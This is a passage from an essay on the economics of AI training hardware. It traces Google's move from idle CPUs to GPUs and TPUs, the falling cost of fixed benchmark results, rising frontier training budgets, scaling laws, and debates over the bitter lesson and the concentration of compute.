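GPUs have a large advantage in every row, but its size varies sevenfold. The purchase ratio is the smallest because it leaves out how long each group kept its machines busy and compares a bulk buyer's price for servers with a university's.

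### The case for using idle CPUs

Google began considering GPUs and other special hardware for its data centres in 2006. According to Jouppi and colleagues, it decided against them because few applications could use such hardware, and it could run those "virtually for free" on excess data-centre capacity. They were describing a general policy and did not mention the DistBelief runs, but it is consistent with Dean's recollection that his team used 16,000 cores because the data centres had them.

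"Virtually free" can be checked against the same paper's power measurements. The 2015 server drew 159 watts when idle and 455 when busy. An idle machine therefore already uses about a third of its full power, and giving it work adds only 296 watts. For 1,000 such machines over three days, the additional electricity costs

1,000 × 0.296 kW × 72 h × 1.45 × $0.07 = $2,163.

Google's servers of 2012 had fewer cores and would probably have added less. The company had already paid for the machines, the building and the cooling equipment, and would have paid the same if the servers had sat idle. For this reason, Moreira and Moreno found that keeping servers busier is an efficient way to lower the total cost of computing.

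For a single experiment, then, Google faced a choice between about $2,200 of electricity and $20,000 of new GPU servers. The comparison changes as experiments accumulate:

| Number of runs | Idle CPU servers | New GPU servers, with electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,200 | $20,015 |
| 10 | $22,000 | $20,150 |
| 100 | $220,000 | $21,500 |

The GPU servers pay for themselves after about ten runs. The cat paper involved six large runs, so one research project could come close to that number. On hardware costs alone, idle CPUs made sense for a first attempt but not for a long research programme.

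Other costs favoured the CPUs for somewhat longer. Coates and colleagues had to write the software that let three GPU servers train a billion-parameter network. If an engineer costs $500 a day, 40 days of that work would cost as much as the servers. DistBelief also took engineering work, but dozens of teams went on to use it. Adding GPUs to the data centres also meant maintaining a second kind of machine.

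DistBelief was also well suited to borrowed machines, because a replica could give its servers back to another job without halting the other replicas.

### Three minutes of speech a day

Google's reasoning changed when neural networks moved from research into products. Training a network is an occasional job that can wait for quiet hours, but inference, which means running the trained network, happens every time someone uses the product, and the user expects an immediate answer.

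According to Jouppi and colleagues, Google's engineers projected in 2013 that if people searched by voice for three minutes a day, with neural networks recognising the speech, the computing demands on the company's data centres would double. In *TPU transformation* (Gartenberg, 2024), a retrospective on Google's own site, Dean called the projection "back-of-the-napkin math" and said it assumed hundreds of millions of users.

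Google has not published the working, but its 2011 speech tests give a sense of the scale. The fastest CPU program in those tests took 0.36 seconds to process one second of speech. If it used a single core, three minutes of speech would take 65 core-seconds, and for 100 million people the daily total would be

100,000,000 × 65 / 3,600 = 1.8 million core-hours.

The cat experiment used 1.15 million core-hours. Recognising speech for 100 million people would take one and a half times that much every day. Most of that computing would be needed while people were awake and using Google's other services, so machines left idle at night could not supply it.

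Accounts of the forecast differ. Jouppi (2017), in *Quantifying the performance of the TPU, our first machine learning chip*, dates the concern to about 2011, when Google began using deep networks more widely in its products. The Chip Letter's *Google's First Tensor Processing Unit* reports that Google would have had to add two or three times as many servers as it had. Google's own accounts consistently refer to doubling, which is the safer figure.

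### A chip for running networks, GPUs for training them

Google responded by starting to design its first TPU, a chip for inference, and by buying GPUs for training. It wanted the chip to deliver ten times the performance per dollar of a GPU. The project began in late 2013, according to slides by Jouppi, and the first TPUs were running in data centres 15 months later.

GPUs were less attractive for inference because of limits on response time. A GPU needs large batches to run fast, but collecting a batch keeps the earliest users waiting. One of Google's applications had to answer 99% of requests within 7 milliseconds. *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks* reports that under this limit, a GPU reached 37% of its speed without the limit, a CPU 42%, and the TPU 80%. Averaged over six applications, one chip of Nvidia's K80 card was 1.9 times as fast as a CPU, while a TPU was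 29 times as fast.

The TPU gained much of its speed by doing less. Most of its arithmetic took place in a grid of 256 by 256 units, each of which multiplied two 8-bit whole numbers and added the result to a running total in every cycle. At 700 megahertz, that gives a peak of

256 × 256 × 2 × 700 million = 92 trillion operations per second.

Training at the time needed floating-point numbers, so it stayed on GPUs. Training could use large batches because no user was waiting for a result.

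To judge whether the TPU was worth its price, Google used total cost of ownership, which adds the purchase price of a machine to the cost of running it over its lifetime. Since the engineers could not publish prices, they used electricity consumption as a stand-in, on the grounds that the two are correlated:

| Performance per watt, relative to a CPU server | GPU server | TPU server |
|---|---|---|
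| Including the CPUs that control the accelerators | 2.1 | 34 |
| Accelerators alone | 2.9 | 83 |

By this measure, the TPU was 16 to 29 times better than the GPU. Electricity is an imperfect substitute for price because it leaves out the cost of designing the chip, but Jouppi's slides also report a more than tenfold advantage in total cost of ownership.

The cost of designing a chip is the same however many the company makes, so a custom chip pays off only if the company needs a lot of them. A design that cost $30 million (an invented figure) would add $3,000 to the cost of each chip if the company made 10,000, but $300 if it made 100,000. Andy Swing, a Google hardware engineer, told Gartenberg that the team expected to build fewer than 10,000 chips and ended up building more than 100,000.

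Google later made chips for training too. Jouppi told Gartenberg that by late 2014 the company's training capacity had begun to limit its production of new models. Google therefore built the second TPU into a training machine that linked 256 chips. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that the machine was deployed in 2017 and that the performance of a complete system has since grown 3,600-fold.

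### The order for 40,000 GPUs

The best-known figure for Google's move to GPUs is the roughly $130 million it spent on an order of 40,000 Nvidia GPUs in 2014. The Chip Letter takes this account from *Genius Makers*, a 2021 book by the journalist Cade Metz. When Krizhevsky arrived at Google in 2013, he found all its networks running on CPUs. He bought a GPU machine from a local electronics shop, put it in a closet near his desk and trained his networks on it. Inside Angle's *AI Talk*, a review of the book, gives the same order size and price, dates the request to the spring and adds that management hesitated at first.

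These two accounts don't confirm each other, since both rely on Metz. Jouppi and colleagues independently confirm that Google bought GPUs for training after the 2013 forecast, but not how many or at what price. The reported price is at least plausible. It works out at

$130,000,000 / 40,000 = $3,250 per GPU,

about eight times the price of one of Stanford's gaming cards. Google would not have installed gaming cards on this scale, because its data centres required processors that detect errors in their own memory, and cards built for data centres cost much more. The $130 million may also have included servers or networking.

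If the figures are right, Google spent 130 times the reported price of the 1,000-server cluster on GPUs, which it had thought unnecessary a few years earlier. Spread over three years, the order cost about $119,000 a day. Companies make purchases this large when they expect to keep the machines busy, and by 2014 many teams at Google wanted to train networks.

### Where the argument from spare capacity fails

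Spare servers are cheap to use only until they are all busy. A company with 1,000 idle servers can run an experiment that needs all of them for the price of electricity, but to run a second one at the same time, it must buy another 1,000 servers. Once a company can predict that a job will need a certain amount of computing every day, it has to include that job when it decides how many servers to buy, so the job's cost includes a share of the purchase. The right comparison is then between new CPU servers and new GPU servers, and the GPU servers cost much less for the same amount of training.

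Machines may also look idle when other people want them. Jouppi and colleagues mention that Google's servers could run other data-centre jobs on any idle cores, so a training run might take computing time from another team even at night. The opportunity cost is then

machine-hours × share of them that others would have used × value of an hour to those users.

The cat experiment used 72,000 machine-hours. Their cost is $3,600 if others would have used half of them for work worth 10 cents an hour, and $98,000 if customers would have rented all of them at Amazon's 2015 prices. Google's engineers described the capacity as excess, which suggests that the real cost was low, but nobody has published how busy the servers were in 2012.

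A data centre can also run short of power. Koomey points out in *The value of one watt of savings from more efficient IT equipment* that when a data centre has reached its power limit, electricity wasted on one component could have powered another server doing useful work. He thinks the great majority of data centres are constrained in this way. A site can have idle servers and still be unable to add new ones, so a company that needs to expand has a reason to prefer chips that do more work per watt, even if it is not yet using all the servers it owns.

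Google's argument never applied to outsiders. Coates and colleagues wrote that a cluster of 1,000 machines was probably beyond the reach of most researchers. A university with no servers of its own could rent the equivalent of Google's cluster for three days, at $98,000 or more, or buy Stanford's three GPU servers for $20,000 and keep them. Small companies made similar choices. Zak Stone, who later founded Google's programme for renting out TPUs, told Gartenberg that his 2012 start-up built its servers from used gaming GPUs bought online.

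Google itself now appears to need more hardware than it owns. Rallies' *Google Signs $920M Monthly Deal for 110,000 Nvidia GPUs* reports that the company agreed to rent about 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029. That is about $8,400 a month per GPU, and one month's rent is seven times the reported price of the whole 2014 order.

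## Cheaper training and larger budgets

A dollar buys much more arithmetic than it did in 2014, but Google now spends far more on GPUs because its use of computing has grown faster than the price has fallen.

### Unit cost, total spending and rebound

The unit cost of training is the price of reaching a fixed result once, such as a given accuracy on a given set of images. Total spending is the unit cost multiplied by the quantity that people buy. If the unit cost falls by a factor of a and the quantity grows by a factor of b, then

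new spending / old spending = b / a,

so spending rises only when demand grows by a larger factor than the price falls. Suppose a training run costs $1,000 and laboratories pay for 100 runs a year, or $100,000 in total. The price then falls to $100:

| Runs per year after the fall | Growth in demand | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | $10,000 |
| 500 | 5 times | $50,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 times | $100,000 |
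| 3,000 | 30 times | $300,000 |

With 500 runs a year, the laboratories save $50,000 instead of the $90,000 they might have expected. Economists call this loss of expected savings the rebound effect. With 3,000 runs, the rebound more than cancels the saving. This extreme case is called the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) applies the name to AI, where use of computing is growing faster than prices are falling, so total spending keeps rising.

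Laboratories rarely respond to lower prices by repeating the same run 30 times. They train a larger network, so it is often easier to measure quantity in arithmetic operations. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computation in leading language models' training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Together these imply that the cost of a run grows each year by a factor of

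5 / 1.49 = 3.4,

which is close to the 3.5 that Epoch AI gives for training costs.

Falling prices alone probably did not cause this growth. A 49% gain in performance per dollar is equivalent to a price cut of about a third, which would not normally make customers buy five times as much. Computing must also have become more valuable to them.

### The price of a fixed ImageNet result

The best record of unit cost comes from Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench*, a competition that ran from 2017 to 2020. Entrants trained a network on ImageNet-1k until it reached 93% top-5 accuracy. The organisers ranked the entries by training time and by the cost of renting the machines from a public cloud. Petrik (2018), in *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results*, describes the early entries, and the competition's final tables give the later ones:

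| Entry | Cost |
|---|---|
| First entry, eight Nvidia K80 GPUs | $1,112.64 |
| April 2018, ResNet-50 on a Google TPU | $58.53 |
| April 2018, AmoebaNet on a Google TPU | $49.30 |
| September 2018, ResNet-50 on a Google TPU | $12.60 |
| March 2020, ResNet-50 on one Alibaba server | $7.43 |

The cost fell 150-fold in about two and a half years, to $7.43. Stanford then stopped accepting entries, and *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) refers readers to a successor, MLPerf, for later measurements. MLPerf ranks systems by training time, not price, so $7.43 is still the last figure in the series.

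The 150-fold drop overstates how fast the best methods improved, because the first entry was a weak baseline. It took more than ten days on eight GPUs, or about 2,000 GPU-hours. Goyal and colleagues at Facebook had already trained ResNet-50 to a similar accuracy in 232 GPU-hours on newer cards. The cost fell 88-fold by September 2018, but only 1.7-fold over the next 18 months.

A few pairs of entries differ by a single change. Google trained ResNet-50 twice on the same type of TPU machine, with consecutive versions of TensorFlow, and the newer version cut the time from 12 hours 26 minutes to 8 hours 53 minutes. Replacing ResNet-50 with AmoebaNet, which Google found by automated search, lowered the cost by another 16%. Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* (2018) examined which optimisations mattered in the best entry for CIFAR-10, a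 smaller image collection. The entry needed chips with 16-bit arithmetic, software that could use them, and a training method suited to large mini-batches.

The competition results also show how much more faster training cost. Alibaba trained ResNet-50 on one server for $7.43, and on 16 servers of the same type for $14.42, roughly double. The larger run took 2 minutes 38 seconds. If Alibaba paid the same hourly rate per server in both runs, the single server took about 22 minutes, so using 16 servers saved about 19 minutes, a speedup of about 8 and an efficiency of 52%.

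### Cheaper operations and fewer of them

The cost of reaching a fixed result is

unit cost = operations needed × price per operation.

Better hardware lowers the price per operation. Algorithmic progress, which includes better network designs and training methods, lowers the number of operations needed.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, looked for the network that could be trained to AlexNet's accuracy with the least computation. By 2019, the best one needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet. Over the same seven years, Moore's law, the tendency of chips to double their transistor count about every two years, would have made each operation about 11 times cheaper. Together, the two would have cut the cost of reaching AlexNet's accuracy about 480-fold, with algorithms contributing more than hardware.

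The calculated gain also depends on the baseline. If Krizhevsky and colleagues had stopped training AlexNet after 62 epochs instead of 90, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold one.

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a statistical model to ImageNet results and estimated that the computation needed for a given accuracy halves every nine months (95% confidence interval: 4 to 25 months). They also found that better algorithms had contributed about as much to progress on ImageNet as additional computation had.

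Estimates for language models are higher and much less certain. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* covers only models that reached some level of ability with less training computation than any earlier model. Its estimate depends partly on how much weight the author chose to give each level of ability.

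| Estimate | Fixed result | Yearly fall in computation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7 times |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet accuracy | 2.5 times (1.4 to 8) |
| Epoch AI | Language model ability | 10 times (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Language model ability | 60 times |

Companies now publish little about how they train their models, so researchers have few data points. Ho also pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, are not very different in design. If efficiency had improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would have to be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's.

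Ho suggested two explanations. Developers have greatly improved their training data, partly by using text generated by stronger models, so much of the apparent algorithmic progress may be progress in data. Some innovations also save a larger share of computation in larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for processing text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest target for the loss, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. If this pattern holds at larger scales, part of the measured gain in efficiency comes from spending more on computing, and the contributions of algorithms and hardware are less separate than the formula implies.

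The price of running a trained model has also fallen quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given test score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for $0.0004 a question. Thompson (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated a 5- to 10-fold fall each year. Some of a price drop can come from competition reducing profit margins, so Thompson excluded this effect by using models that anyone can download. After also adjusting for cheaper hardware, Thompson attributed about a threefold yearly gain to algorithms. Thompson also notes that much of the progress on difficult tests has come from using more expensive models.

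### The rising cost of the largest runs

In its 2018 analysis *AI and Compute*, OpenAI found that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than elevenfold growth a year. Training AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, took 300,000 times as much computation as training AlexNet.

Growth has been slower since then. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that training computation for notable models had grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The highest estimate, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is two billion times the 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations that Epoch AI lists for AlexNet. If the trend OpenAI reported in 2018 had continued, the largest training run would now be several hundred thousand times larger than it is.

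Epoch AI estimated the cost of a training run by adding hardware depreciation during the run to the price of the electricity. Across 45 leading models, the cost grew 2.4-fold a year, and at that rate the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027. Epoch AI's newer estimate is growth of 3.5-fold a year. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg used Epoch AI's database to track the most expensive run known at each date and found only a tenfold rise between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, or about twofold a year. This estimate may be too low because the database has no computation figure for many of the newest leading models.

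Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took 246 million hours of Nvidia H100 GPU time, equivalent to running 100,000 of the GPUs for more than three months. Few recent models have such a detailed estimate. It is based on xAI's public statements, which are often vague, so it could be well off.

| | Google, 2012 | Stanford, 2013 | Grok 4, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine time | 72,000 server-hours | 576 GPU-hours | 246 million GPU-hours |
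| Cost to rent | $98,000 | $270 | $490 million |

The rents for 2012 and 2013 are based on Amazon's 2015 prices. Epoch AI also calculated Grok 4's cost from the wear on the GPUs and the electricity, and again got $490 million. The two estimates may match because GPU rental companies work on thin margins, or because Epoch AI assumed the GPUs would lose their value quickly. For Google's 2012 run, by contrast, renting would have cost about 14 times as much as owning the servers. Electricity made up only $25 million to $62 million of Grok 4's cost, based on 310 gigawatt-hours at Epoch AI's range of 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

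Companies spend even more on research before a final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies:

| Company | Spending on computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, 2024–25 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, 2024–25 | $141 million | 22.6% |

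The ratio was similar in the cat paper, where the famous run was one of at least six large ones.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. These totals also include the cost of running models for customers.

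Data centres have grown too. Stanford's larger cluster had 64 gaming GPUs. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equal to about 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt data-centre campus costs about $41 billion. The combined capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle rose from $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, and is projected to exceed $800 billion in 2026. In April, Axios had put the 2026 total for the large cloud companies at nearly $700 billion.

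*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts US spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. This figure is a poor guide to the cost of training, because the same data centres also run finished models and host ordinary cloud services.

### Why anyone wanted more computing

A laboratory will pay for a larger run only if it expects a better result. The billion-parameter networks of 2012 and 2013 gave little reason to expect one, since Stanford's larger network did worse than its smaller one. A year later, Chilimbi and colleagues at Microsoft got higher accuracy from larger networks, but nobody could predict how much a given amount of extra computing would improve accuracy.

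Scaling laws made the gains predictable. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates the loss to the size of the network, the amount of data or the amount of computation. Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu reported regularities of this kind for several tasks in 2017. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published the version that had the most influence on language models. They found that if the size of the network and the amount of text are well chosen,

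loss is proportional to C^(−0.05),

where C is the computation used in training. The loss measures how badly the network predicts the next piece of text. Ten times the computation multiplies it by 10^(−0.05) = 0.89, an improvement of 11%. The trend held across eight orders of magnitude in computation, a range of 100 million to one.

According to the formula, halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times as much computation. But a laboratory could now train a series of small networks, draw a line through their results, and estimate how well a run a hundred times larger would do before paying for it.

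Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the recipe in 2022. Kaplan's group had recommended putting most of any extra computation into a larger network. Hoffmann's group trained more than 400 networks and concluded that the number of parameters N and the number of pieces of text D should grow in equal proportion. One of their fits was

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

The constant 1.69 is a floor that no amount of computing can get below, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the network grows and the third as the data grows. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, by the same count of six operations per connection that applies to image networks. DeepMind tested the idea by training a new model, Chinchilla, on a budget similar to that of its earlier model Gopher:

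| | Parameters | Pieces of text | Operations | Loss from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.94 |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on most tests and, with a quarter of the parameters, was also much cheaper to run.

This may explain Stanford's disappointing result. Coates and colleagues increased the number of parameters sixfold but kept the same 10 million images. In Hoffmann's formula, a larger network shrinks only the second term, so the third soon dominates. The comparison is loose, because the formula describes language models, and the Stanford group scored single neurons instead of measuring the loss on new images. The group suggested that very large networks might need different algorithms, which could also be right.

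Scaling laws predict a model's loss but not how much customers will pay for a lower one. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* states that training with more computation, power and data has consistently led to better performance. This fairly summarises the models companies have released, but they have little reason to publicise large runs that failed. User demand is more direct evidence that the improvements were worth paying for. Axios reported in April 2026 that the industry was not buying enough computing to meet that demand, even with record investment.

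### The bitter lesson and its critics

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that the falling price of computation favors general methods that can use more of it, mainly search and learning. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods overtook them each time. Sutton reasoned that as computation gets cheaper, a method that looks wasteful today becomes affordable within a few years, while a method that depends on expert knowledge improves only as fast as experts can add that knowledge.

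The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that people had designed convolutional networks using their knowledge that an object looks the same wherever it appears in an image. People also design each network and collect its training data, so Brooks thought human ingenuity had moved to a different part of the work. He also objected that computing uses considerable energy and that Moore's law was slowing down. Max Welling, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, argued that built-in knowledge remains necessary where data is scarce.

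The results of the 2012 image networks support Brooks's argument. Toronto's convolutional network, which had this knowledge built in, was far more accurate on the 2009 release of ImageNet than Google's network, which did not share weights, even though Google trained on a cluster.

Sutton's essay accepts convolution as a minimal assumption compared with the hand-designed features that came before. Later results also show that the value of built-in knowledge depends on scale. In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested transformers on images. Transformers assume much less about images than convolutional networks do. They did worse than convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet-1k alone, but better when first trained on 300 million images. With enough data and computing, the network could learn what designers had previously built in.

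The LSTM comparison points to a middle position, in which cheaper computing helps methods that can use it, but people still have to find those methods. Extra computing could not improve results so much until someone had invented the transformer. Le and colleagues had found the same thing on a smaller scale in 2012, when K-means and conventional autoencoders gained little from 1,000 machines.

### Who can afford to take part

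Coates and colleagues, including Ng, hoped in 2013 that their cheap cluster would allow much wider research on very large networks, because other groups could build their own. AlexNet had already been trained on two gaming cards, and for several years researchers with one or two GPUs continued to make important progress.

In the later DAWNBench competition, fast.ai, a small organisation that teaches deep learning, trained ResNet-50 in 2 hours 58 minutes for $72.50 on one rented server with eight GPUs. Intel took 3 hours 26 minutes on 128 CPU servers, or about 440 server-hours compared with fast.ai's three. Fast.ai's software also saved time by training on small versions of the images first and larger ones later. insideHPC's *Fast.ai Trains Neural Net in Record Time with Super Convergence* (2018) reports that fast.ai's CIFAR-10 entries were both the fastest and the cheapest. A group from Cornell,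 Google and the start-up SayMosaic set the speed record in the question-answering task with a single gaming graphics card.

Concern about concentration returned as the largest training runs grew. For *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed studied about 171,000 papers from 57 computer science conferences. After 2012, large technology companies and the 50 highest-ranked universities increased their share of papers at the main AI conferences, while the share from universities ranked below 200 fell. Companies that worked with universities mostly chose elite ones. Ahmed and Wahed attributed the change largely to unequal access to computing. Their evidence for the timing is stronger than their evidence for the cause, since the companies also had more data and could pay researchers more.

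By 2026 the gap in budgets was far larger. According to Our World in Data, the seven models with the highest estimated training computation all came from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Ownership of the machines is less concentrated. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most capacity together probably used less than half, though it expected their share to grow.

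A university now needs far more money to match the leaders. In 2013, $20,000 bought three servers that could train a larger network than Google's. At $2 an hour, the same sum now rents an H100 for 10,000 hours, which provides about 1/25,000 of the computation used to train Grok 4.

The best reply to this worry is that the cost of matching any given older result keeps falling. If the operations needed to match Grok 4 fall at the rates Ho considered plausible, and the price per operation falls by Epoch AI's factor of 1.49 a year, then:

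| Yearly fall in operations needed | Yearly fall in cost | Years until a $490 million result costs $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.0 times | 9.3 |
| 10 times | 14.9 times | 3.7 |
| 50 times | 74.5 times | 2.3 |

Groups that follow the leaders can also save on research, because they know which ideas worked and can train on text the leading models produce. If they do save this way, final training runs should make up a larger share of their computing. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and judged that three companies were too few to show whether it holds generally.

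Small laboratories may not get the full benefit of these savings. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that the most important innovations save more in large runs. If so, a group with $20,000 gains less efficiency from them than a company with $490 million. Leading runs are also getting more expensive. If their cost keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, it will rise about a hundredfold, to some $50 billion, in the 3.7 years it takes for Grok 4's result to become affordable at $20,000.
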